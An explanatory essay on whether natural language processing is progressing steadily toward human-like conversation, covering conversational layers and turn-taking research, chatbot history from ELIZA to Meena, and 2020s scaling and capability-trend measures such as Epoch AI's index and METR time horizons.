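# Is natural language processing progressing steadily toward human-like conversation?

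## What would count as human-like conversation, and as steady progress toward it?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to handle written and spoken language. These systems translate documents, transcribe speech and search archives, but they handled open-ended conversation badly until large language models (LLMs) were developed. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, through further training, to answer questions, reason and converse. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs.

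Whether natural language processing is progressing steadily toward human-like conversation is a forecasting question with two parts, and answering either requires defining "steady" and "human-like". The first part is whether machine conversation has improved at a constant, rising or falling rate. The second is how much of human conversation machines can reproduce. A system can write well-formed replies and still lack much of what people use when they talk, such as timing, a voice, tact, a face, and a sense of what the two speakers have already settled.

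### How a language model produces a reply

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The sofa won't fit through the", "door" might get 70%, "window" 5% and "giraffe" almost nothing. The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

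The probabilities come from training on an enormous quantity of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. The network learns grammar and facts about furniture because they help it predict, without anyone programming them in.

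A network with only this training continues text rather than answering it. Given a question, it may add five more, as if writing an exam paper. So developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on feedback. Human raters, or other models, compare two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the better one more probable. Much of a chatbot's manner therefore comes from what raters happened to like. Developers also set problems with checkable answers, such as sums and computer programs. The model writes out its working, and training reinforces working that leads to a right answer.

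The network itself retains nothing between turns. For each reply, the software gives it the conversation so far, up to some limit, and perhaps notes from earlier chats. In a text chat, the network also does not have to judge when to speak, because the user presses a key to end a turn and its own turn ends with the end marker.

### The layers of a conversation

Suppose Ana phones her friend Ben. "You know the sofa at my sister's?" she says, and stops. "The green one?" "Yeah. Could you help me move it on Saturday?" Ben is silent for most of a second, then says "Saturday…", drawing the word out, and Ana immediately says, "Or Sunday, if that's easier." On Sunday they are carrying the sofa on the stairs, one at each end. "Bit more," says Ana, tipping her head to the left, and Ben swings his end round the banister.

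An LLM could easily write the *wording* of every line here. But the exchange also needs *common ground*, since "it" means the green sofa only because Ana and Ben have just settled that. *Timing* matters because Ana learns something from Ben's silence before he speaks. *Voice* matters because a drawn-out "Saturday" conveys a reluctance that the written word doesn't. Offering Sunday takes *social judgement*, since it spares Ben from having to refuse. And nobody could act on "bit more" without seeing Ana's *face and body* and the banister.

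This six-way division is a convenience, but theorists who start elsewhere reach a similar list. Levinson (2023), in *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, notes that the world's roughly 7,000 languages differ at every level from sounds to meanings, and names four things that stay the same when people use them: signals from the face and body that accompany speech, fast turn-taking, turns that answer earlier turns, and the reading of intentions. Languages vary most in their wording, which is also what text-trained machines learned first.

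Schlangen (2023), in *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do*, considers what face-to-face conversation requires of a machine. People who meet face to face are independent, so each can act while the other is acting. Each must continuously track the scene, the conversation so far, and the other's beliefs and wishes. Schlangen criticizes NLP researchers for mostly choosing tasks to suit their methods, such as written questions about a picture in which one side always asks and the other always answers. In Schlangen's view, the field had made little progress on face-to-face interaction in the previous decade compared with text. That assessment is best read as a baseline for progress since 2023.

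The layers a test can cover depend on the medium. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares media by what they permit. People talking face to face share a place, see and hear each other, receive words as they are produced, and can both send signals at once. The telephone removes the shared place and the sight. Typing between terminals also removes sound and, in most versions, the ability to send at the same time, though it lets people reread what they wrote. A text chat can therefore test wording, common ground and a good part of social judgement. A phone call adds timing and voice, and only a meeting in a shared space can test every layer. A machine that passes for a person in a typed Turing test has been tested on about half of the layers.

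### Common ground

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and believe they share. Clark and Brennan's main claim is that uttering a sentence is not enough to add to common ground. In one exchange from a corpus of recorded British talk, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she answers "no". Alan's first sentence was a well-formed question, but in Clark and Brennan's view he had not yet managed to ask it, because Barbara had not understood.

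A contribution thus has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. That evidence may be a nod, an "mhm", continued attention or a fitting next turn. A fitting answer both accepts the question and moves the conversation forward, which keeps the process from running on forever. The two need only believe that the hearer has understood well enough for their present purposes, so the standard varies with the purpose. In calls to British directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, though such repetition would be odd in gossip.

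People also share the work of conversation. Clark and Brennan argue that speakers try to minimise their combined effort, and will produce a poor sentence if the other person can easily repair it. Ana's "the sofa at my sister's?" is vague, and Ben fixes it in three words. Flawless paragraphs are therefore weak evidence of human-like talk, and a machine that always produces them, without ever checking for understanding, converses in a way people mostly don't.

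People judging LLMs can easily mistake the transcript that the software gives the model for common ground. If Ben had suggested hiring a van and Ana had ignored the suggestion, it would be in the transcript even though they had agreed on nothing. Over a long conversation, a partner has to track what both sides accepted and what they later took back.

### The human yardstick for timing

In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson used tape recordings of ordinary talk to set out the rules by which people take turns speaking. They started by observing that, although nobody fixes the order or length of turns beforehand, overwhelmingly one person speaks at a time, overlaps are common but brief, and most changes of speaker come with little or no gap.

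Their explanation begins with the units from which speakers build turns: a word, a phrase, a clause, a sentence. Listeners can see the end of such a unit coming, and at each possible end the same rules apply:

1. If the current speaker has picked the next one, say by asking someone a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak.
2. If not, whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the next possible end.

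Ana's question picked Ben, so under these rules the silence that followed was his, and Ana could take it as a sign.

Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, examined turn-taking in 348 American telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk. One person spoke alone 77% of the time, nobody spoke 19% of the time, and both spoke at once less than 4% of the time. Yet 30% of speaker changes involved some overlap, most typically of about a tenth of a second. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved a brief token of agreement or a backchannel (a short signal from the listener, such as "mhm", that does not take the turn). A machine that never overlapped with its user would therefore not be very human-like.

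*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) tested anthropologists' reports of big cultural differences by measuring the gap between a question and its response in ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. The team videotaped daily life, and each member picked out 350 questions with their responses, according to Scientific American's *Universal Social Rules Underlie Languages*. The gap averaged about 200 milliseconds (ms) across the ten languages, and each language's average was within about 250 ms of that mean. Japanese speakers were fastest at 7 ms and Danish speakers slowest at 468 ms, with English speakers at 236 ms.

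These figures need some care as a standard for machines. The researchers counted a nod or an audible breath as the start of a response, which shortens the gaps. Other studies that Levinson and Torreira tabulate put English at 410 to 480 ms. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* (2013) found a median of 30 ms between women and 130 ms between men across all speaker changes in a large set of American phone calls. *Expanded transition spaces* cites an average of 750 ms between question and answer among speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, though from only 62 pairs. *Human turn-taking development*, a review, cites a comparison of 24 languages that found an average of 59 ms. The human standard is therefore a range a few hundred milliseconds wide, and it depends on who is talking and how the gaps are measured.

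Even the slow end of the band is hard to explain. In laboratory tests, people take about 600 ms to start naming a picture they are shown. Levinson and Torreira break this down into roughly 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 ms to find the word and 350 ms to prepare its sounds. People take about 1,500 ms to start a simple sentence describing a scene. If they listened first and planned afterwards, conversation would be full of one-second gaps, so they must begin planning while the other person is still talking and predict when that person will stop.

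Heldner and Edlund, who measured gaps between turns in Dutch, Swedish and English, disputed that listeners need to predict when a speaker will finish. More than 40% of the gaps exceeded 200 ms, which they thought was long enough for people simply to react to the silence. Levinson and Torreira argue that reacting would take too long. Consonants such as *p* and *t* contain silences of up to 180 ms, so a listener needs about 200 ms to know that speech has stopped. Choosing between even two ready-made replies takes another 350 ms. That makes 550 ms, but between 70% and 82% of responses arrive within 500 ms. A voice system that relies on silence alone must also wait about 200 ms, the length of the average human gap, before it does anything else.

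Experiments support the idea that people start planning a reply while they are still listening. Bögels and colleagues asked quiz questions whose decisive clue ("also called 007") came either in the middle or at the end. People answered about 300 ms sooner when the clue came early, and brain recordings showed signs of speech preparation within half a second of the clue. Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, reviews this work and accepts that listening and planning overlap, but doubts that people always plan as early as they can. In one study, participants who could see from the start what they would have to describe waited to plan until their partner had nearly finished. Meyer adds that some apparently quick replies are not replies at all. In a German corpus, 24% of the speech segments came from stretches where both people were talking in parallel, and another 23% were backchannels. Even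 so, the core of the account has held up. *Do frequency and frequency-related measures signal turn completion?*, from late 2025, still calls early planning plus a late "go" signal the consensus model.

The length of the pause before a reply also affects how people interpret it. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 ms or more go with unwelcome answers, and that listeners in experiments begin to infer reluctance at about 600 ms. A voice assistant that pauses for a second before every "yes" will therefore sound reluctant.

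### What "steady" could mean

Steady progress can mean adding the same amount each year (linear growth) or multiplying by the same factor each year (exponential growth). Suppose a system could hold a natural phone call for five minutes last year and can hold one for ten minutes now. Five years from now, it would manage 35 minutes if growth is linear and 320 if it is exponential, and two data points are not enough to tell which.

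Progress can also follow an S-shape, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near a ceiling. Early on, an S-curve looks exponential, and in the middle it looks linear. Any score with a maximum has to flatten eventually, so a flattening score may only mean that it is close to the test's maximum. Or progress may come in steps, with a jump when somebody finds a new method and little movement until the next one. Small steps are hard to interpret because companies release models at intervals, so even smooth improvement in the laboratory would look like a series of steps to the public.

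Whether progress looks steady can depend on the scale used to measure it. For example, a system might get 40% of its replies wrong one year, then 20%, 10% and 5% in the next three. The last column below assumes that errors are independent.

| Year | Wrong replies | Gain in right replies | Replies per mistake | Conversations of 20 replies with no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | 2.5 | 0.004% |
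| 2 | 20% | 20 points | 5 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 10 points | 10 | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 5 points | 20 | 36% |

Across the same four numbers, progress is slowing sharply when measured in points gained, exactly constant in halvings of the error rate, and speeding up in replies per mistake. On the measure in the last column, little changes for two years and then the system seems to improve suddenly. All four descriptions are correct. For conversation there is a case for the last two measures, since people notice how long a partner goes without a blunder, but forecasters should say which scale they are using and ideally choose it before seeing the data.

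For some layers, pushing a measure further helps only up to a point. Cutting a voice system's delay from two seconds to one is progress, and so is cutting it from one second to a quarter, but cutting it much further makes the system interrupt people. Progress on such a measure means reaching the human range and staying there, so a trend that continues past that range no longer shows progress.

The phrase "steady trajectory" also suggests that all the layers advance together along a single path. In one experiment, De Ruiter and colleagues had people press a button when they thought a recorded speaker was about to finish. Listeners did just as well when the researchers flattened the pitch, but much worse when they masked the words. So there is some reason to expect that a better grasp of language would improve timing. The link is only partial, because a later experiment with spliced recordings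 showed that people also use the pitch and length of the final syllable, which ordinary transcripts leave out.

If the layers progress separately, the overall verdict depends on how their scores are combined. A system at human level on five layers and at zero on the sixth averages 83%, which makes it seem nearly finished. Anyone who needs all six at once, as Ben does on the stairs, would score it at zero. On a phone call, though, the missing layer might be one that nobody notices.

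## Was progress from the first chatbots to ChatGPT steady?

Nobody used a consistent measure of machine conversation from the 1960s to 2022, so the evidence on whether it improved steadily comes from contests, user ratings and a few experiments. The oldest benchmark is a forecast by Turing (1950), who proposed a test in which a judge converses by text and must say who is human. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the human after five minutes. He thought this would take computers that could store about 10⁹ binary digits, some 6,000 times the capacity of the machine then running at Manchester. That is 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of an ordinary home computer in 2000, so the hardware he thought necessary was available on schedule.

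### ELIZA

Most histories count ELIZA as the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the mid-1960s and explained its workings in full in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put some of the pieces into a stock phrase. For example, in "It seems that you hate me", the keyword "you" calls up a template that matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This splits the sentence into four parts. The template's rule drops the first part, keeps "hate" and produces "What makes you think I hate you", and it would work equally well with a made-up verb.

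Some refinements made the replies look cleverer. Keywords had ranks, so when a user typed "I know everybody laughed at me", the program could respond to "everybody" rather than "I" and ask who in particular the user was thinking of. When it found no keyword, it typed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier sentence containing "my", which it had stored. In the best-known transcript, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" and, twelve messages later, just "Bullies". That word matched no keyword, so the program retrieved the boyfriend sentence and asked whether the two were connected. Weizenbaum's rule would have produced the same question after any other word it didn't recognise, although the question reads like a therapist making a shrewd link.

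ELIZA's rules broke whenever a sentence lacked the form that the script's author had expected. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) got the original code running again from a printout found in Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. One rule puts whatever follows "your" after "What about your own". This works for "your spoon", but "your spoon is too big" produced the reply "What about your own spoon is too big". Typing "you are 999 today" crashed the program because it treated the number as an address in the computer's memory.

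Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for asking. The user supplies the understanding that the program lacks. Weizenbaum found some people "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, although its largest script at the time had only about 50 keywords.

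Weizenbaum didn't take this as evidence of understanding. He thought the crucial test was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it heard, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything it was told. He also noted that the program was designed to conceal its misunderstandings, whereas a useful partner would have to reveal them. Clark and Brennan later described conversation as depending on evidence of whether people have understood each other, so ELIZA could produce wording of a sort but had no common ground with its users. The 1966 paper gives no success rate, though experimenters have since used ELIZA as a baseline for modern systems.

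### Hand-written chatbots and the Loebner Prize

Programmers went on writing keyword rules like ELIZA's for decades. Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum never intended ELIZA as a chatbot, and wanted to study how people come to credit a machine with understanding. But a copy in the programming language Lisp spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and a short BASIC version reached hobbyists in 1977. ALICE, which Richard Wallace began in 1995, stored its patterns and replies in a format that made it easy to add more. *A Literature Survey of Recent Advances in Chatbots* (Caldarini, Jaf and McGarry, 2022) describes a weakness of such rules, which is that they are specific to one subject, so somebody has to write new ones for each new subject.

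The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test that ran until 2019, shows how far chatbots had progressed. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, it began on 8 November 1991 at Boston's Computer Museum with funding from Hugh Loebner. He offered $25,000 and a silver medal for a program that could fool half the judges in text, and $100,000 and a gold medal for one that also looked and sounded human. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), nobody had yet won either, and each year's most human-like program received $2,000.

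Turing had forecast that by 2000 judges would identify their partners correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. In that year's contest, judges were right 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen, as The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reported. Even the 9% of errors overstates the programs' success, because judges also mistook three of the four human participants for computers at least once. Asking what the letter M looks like upside down was one good way to expose a program. James Moor, the philosopher who ran the event, saw no dramatic improvement on earlier years and thought it would be "a long, long time" before a program could fool someone for five minutes.

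Moor's pessimism still looked sound in 2006. None of the programs could keep a 25-minute conversation going, and MIT Technology Review's *How to Be Human* (2006) called progress "painfully slow". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*, the best program of 2008 fooled 3 of 12 judges.

How much does this plateau say about the field? Less than it seems to, I think one has to conclude from who took part.

 

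Salon (2003) quoted Moor as saying that many AI scientists found the Turing test of little use because their projects had nothing to do with human language. The contest's entrants were mostly enthusiasts, and the judges did not tell them why they had lost. The results therefore reflected what rule-writers could do, while researchers elsewhere were developing the methods that later replaced rules.

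### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest in which a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. The university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, objected that Turing had predicted a 30% success rate for the year 2000 but had not made it the threshold for passing. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) argued that the program, much like ELIZA, repeated the judge's words with small substitutions, reacted to keywords and gave vague answers, and that its persona as a child writing in a second language excused these flaws. Even the inventor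 Ray Kurzweil, who had bet that a machine would pass by 2029 and stood to win, called the claim that the program had passed premature.

The sample was also small. Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges, one more than it needed for exactly 30%, and if the judges decided independently, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 51%. The same program had convinced 29% of judges in 2012. The rise from the 2000 and 2008 figures is weak evidence of steady progress, because the formats and judges differed each time and Goostman's programmers had started work on it in 2001. Its disguise explains the score at least as well as better conversation does.

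### From rules to learning

Researchers in speech recognition and translation had meanwhile turned to statistics. The simplest statistical language model counts how often each word follows the previous two or three in a large collection of text, and uses the counts to estimate probabilities. It improves with more text and needs no hand-written rules. But most longer sequences never occur in any collection, so the model can use only the last few words.

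Neural sequence models, which researchers applied to conversation around 2015, eased that limit. The network processes the conversation one word at a time, updates a list of numbers that summarises it, and generates a reply from the summary. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so what the network learns about sofas carries over to couches. These models often gave replies such as "I don't know", which suit almost any conversation.

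In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that processes each word using all the earlier words directly, rather than a running summary of them. During training it handles all the words of a passage at once, so developers could train far larger networks in the same time. They began pretraining, which means training a single network on enormous amounts of general text before adapting it to any task. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion.

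### Twenty minutes with Alexa

In September 2016, Amazon set a target for spoken small talk with its Alexa Prize. University teams built "socialbots" that the public could talk to through Amazon's voice assistant. The grand prize required a coherent, engaging 20-minute conversation with an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Users rated a bot by saying how they felt about speaking with it again, according to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020).

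*Conversational AI* (2018) reports that the 15 bots in the 2017 Alexa Prize semifinals received an average rating of 2.87 out of 5. The median conversation lasted 1 minute 35 seconds, and between 21% and 29% of replies were wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reports that the winner, Sounding Board, had an average rating of 3.17 in the finals and an average conversation length of 10 minutes 22 seconds. Its conversations lasted about half the required 20 minutes, and its rating was well short of the required 4.

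By the end of the 2018 semifinals, the median conversation length had risen to 128 seconds. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports a 53% gain over 2017, but the gain is 35% when measured against the 95 seconds published for the 2017 semifinals. Either is a large gain for one year, but the median is an odd measure of quality because many people started a conversation by accident and left after a turn or two. No team had won the grand prize by late 2021, when *Athena 2.0* (2021) described the same terms as that year's goal.

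### Meena

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) compared chatbots directly with people in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. Their own chatbot, Google's Meena, was a transformer-based network with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Company volunteers chatted with Mitsuku and XiaoIce, and crowd workers chatted with the other bots, for 14 to 28 turns. Crowd workers then judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but not a specific one. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

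The second question matters because a bot can score well on the first by giving dull replies. The Google team built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, judges found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft.

| Partner | Source of the replies | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
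|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena, full version | Neural network plus filters | – | – | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | Neural network | – | – | 72% |
| Mitsuku | Hand-written rules | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | Replies that people gave in earlier chats | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | Neural network, 762 million parameters | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | Retrieved and generated replies | 45% | 17% | 31% |

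The comparison was not perfectly fair. The Google team had to write part of DialoGPT's software themselves, and Microsoft's XiaoIce, which they tested in Mandarin, was designed to keep users coming back over months. The seven-point gap between Meena and people also doesn't show that Meena was nearly human. About a third of the basic version's conversations ended in repetition, including one in which it told several jokes with the same punchline, that somebody was "outstanding in his field". A hand-written rule that blocked repeated replies accounted for five of the seven points between the two versions.

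The team also trained many versions of Meena and compared their SSA with their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Meena's best perplexity was 10.2, roughly equivalent to choosing each token from ten equally likely options. Across the versions, SSA rose almost linearly as perplexity fell, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA.

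### Plateaus or a smooth rise?

On one reading of this history, chatbots did not get better at conversation until somebody found a new method. ELIZA and Eugene Goostman, almost fifty years apart, relied on similar tricks, and faster computers did little for either. On the other reading, data and computing power grew smoothly throughout, and the results became visible late.

Meena's results support the second reading for the years after neural networks arrived. In 2020 the neural chatbot DialoGPT still scored below Mitsuku, which used hand-written rules, so neural networks alone had not produced better conversation. A larger network trained on more conversational data scored far higher than Mitsuku, and the scores of the versions in between rose smoothly. Anyone comparing only the best available chatbots would have seen no progress from neural networks until they passed Mitsuku's 56%, and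 then a jump. Later work on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and training, described the smooth improvement more precisely.

But the steady progress doesn't extend back to 1966. ELIZA relied on a script written by hand, so more computing power could not improve its replies. Turing's forecast failed for the same reason. By 2000 computers had the memory he expected, but the methods that could use it for conversation did not yet exist. Learning from text broke with this pattern, because more data and computing power then led to better replies.

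Training on human feedback was another change of method that brought a large improvement. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which combined feedback training with a large pretrained model. Because it was free to use in a chat window, many people encountered several years of gains at once.

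Progress up to 2022 was therefore not steady on any measure that users could see. Text prediction improved much more smoothly, at least once networks were learning from it, so a flat record of contest results is weak evidence that the next few years will be flat too. However, Adiwardana and colleagues did not know whether the link between prediction and conversation would hold at lower perplexities, and their scores did not cover humour, empathy or any conversation longer than 28 turns.

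## Are language models now improving at a steady, rising or falling rate?

On most general measures, language models improved faster after 2024 than before, and the faster pace held at least into mid-2026. Progress sped up when developers began training models to reason at length before they answer. Developers have several other ways to improve a model, and the gains from each follow a different curve.

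### What developers can increase

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. Algorithmic efficiency is how much improvement a developer gets per operation, and it rises with better network designs and training methods. Developers can also train on more text or choose it better. Reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that leads to a correct answer, brings out skills that a network rarely shows after training on text alone. A finished model can also use more computation on each answer by writing thousands of words of reasoning before it replies. Models that do this are known as reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

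Researchers have measured the effect of compute most carefully. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and found a simple rule for the loss, which is the average of −log *p* that training lowers:

*L*(*C*) = *k* · *C*^(−α), with α about 0.05

Here *C* is the training compute and *k* is a constant. A tenfold rise in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, whatever the starting point. Meena's perplexity of 10.2 corresponds to a loss of 2.32. If compute rises tenfold, and the network and training text grow to match, the rule gives a loss of 2.07 and a perplexity of 7.9. Another tenfold rise brings the perplexity to 6.3. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

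Under this rule, how steadily models improve depends on how fast compute grows. If developers multiply their compute by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage every year. If they only add the same amount each year, progress soon slows. The rule also can't hold forever, because no model can predict text perfectly, and later versions of the rule include a minimum loss.

Better methods have the same effect as more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, trained on more text, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a developer could match last year's score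 with a sixth of the compute. Using four times as much compute with the new methods would then give the same result as using 24 times as much with last year's.

Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and several took far fewer. GPT-4, from 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, by the estimate in the data behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. By the power law alone, less than five times GPT-4's compute would lower the loss by at most 8%. The improvement from GPT-4 to those Claude models was much larger, so most of it must have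 come from something other than compute.

Prices also fell, which lets developers spend more computation on each answer. The price of a given level of performance is dropping faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history, according to an Epoch AI report summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

No single test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Tests that were hard in 2023 are now too easy to separate the best models, and the old models would score close to zero on today's hard tests. Epoch AI therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one index, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

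The method comes from school examinations. Each model has an unknown ability θ, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the published scores, so two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both of their tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

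Under this formula, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(*a*(θ − *b*)), so a rising straight line on the index means that the odds grow by the same factor each year. If the odds on a test quadruple each year, scores go from 6% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%. Judged by that test alone, progress would seem to speed up and then slow down, although ability rose at a constant rate.

Epoch AI first reported a speed-up using data to December 2025. Its researchers fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record on the index. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. But the bend could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

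Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data on each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test could not show whether progress had risen to a new constant rate or was still accelerating.

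Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models, and described the rise since September 2024 as linear. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. No model had beaten that by the start of September, but twelve weeks is a short time. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by a third of a point, so someone judging the trend in February 2024 could reasonably have concluded that progress had stopped.

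### Task time horizons

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in programming, and gives AI agents the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows the agent succeeding half the time.

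Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives time horizons of roughly 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every 196 days, which is 3.6-fold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives faster rates for the years since 2023, with a doubling time of 165 days on the old set of tasks (4.6-fold a year) and 131 days on a larger new set (6.9-fold a year). The difference between these two rates comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

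The measure has also begun to run out of hard tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could say that it was better than its predecessors but not by how much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recorded in October that METR's page had last been updated on 8 May, so the time horizons can't show whether the pace changed again in the second half of 2026.

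### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even if prediction improves smoothly, the abilities people want from a model might appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models past a certain size did much better. In three-digit arithmetic, for example, GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero, and scores jumped with the 13-billion-parameter version. The paper called an ability emergent if it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If parts of conversation are emergent in this sense, a flat trend in tact or humour today would be little help in predicting next year's models.

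Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that a jump can come from the way researchers score the task. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, and only a perfect answer counts, its score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 97%, the score rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 86%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The team also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition networks by choosing such a rule.

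Their argument shows that many jumps are compatible with smooth underlying improvement. The jumps still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and an all-or-nothing score is often the one users care about. The argument also gives forecasters little help in advance, since they have to know which smooth quantity to watch and what level of it matters.

Events in 2026 show that a model's loss can be measured well even when nobody can predict when a particular skill will appear. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models over several years. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. When OpenAI's researchers moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki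 stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

### The case for a slowdown

There were good reasons to expect progress to slow. Developers can collect the world's public text only once, and training repeatedly on the same text adds less and less. Under the power law, each further tenfold rise in compute costs ten times as much as the last and lowers the loss slightly less. Test scores also level off as they near the maximum.

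For a while OpenAI's figures fitted this expectation. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forecaster who looked only at how well the networks predicted text would have called the period a plateau.

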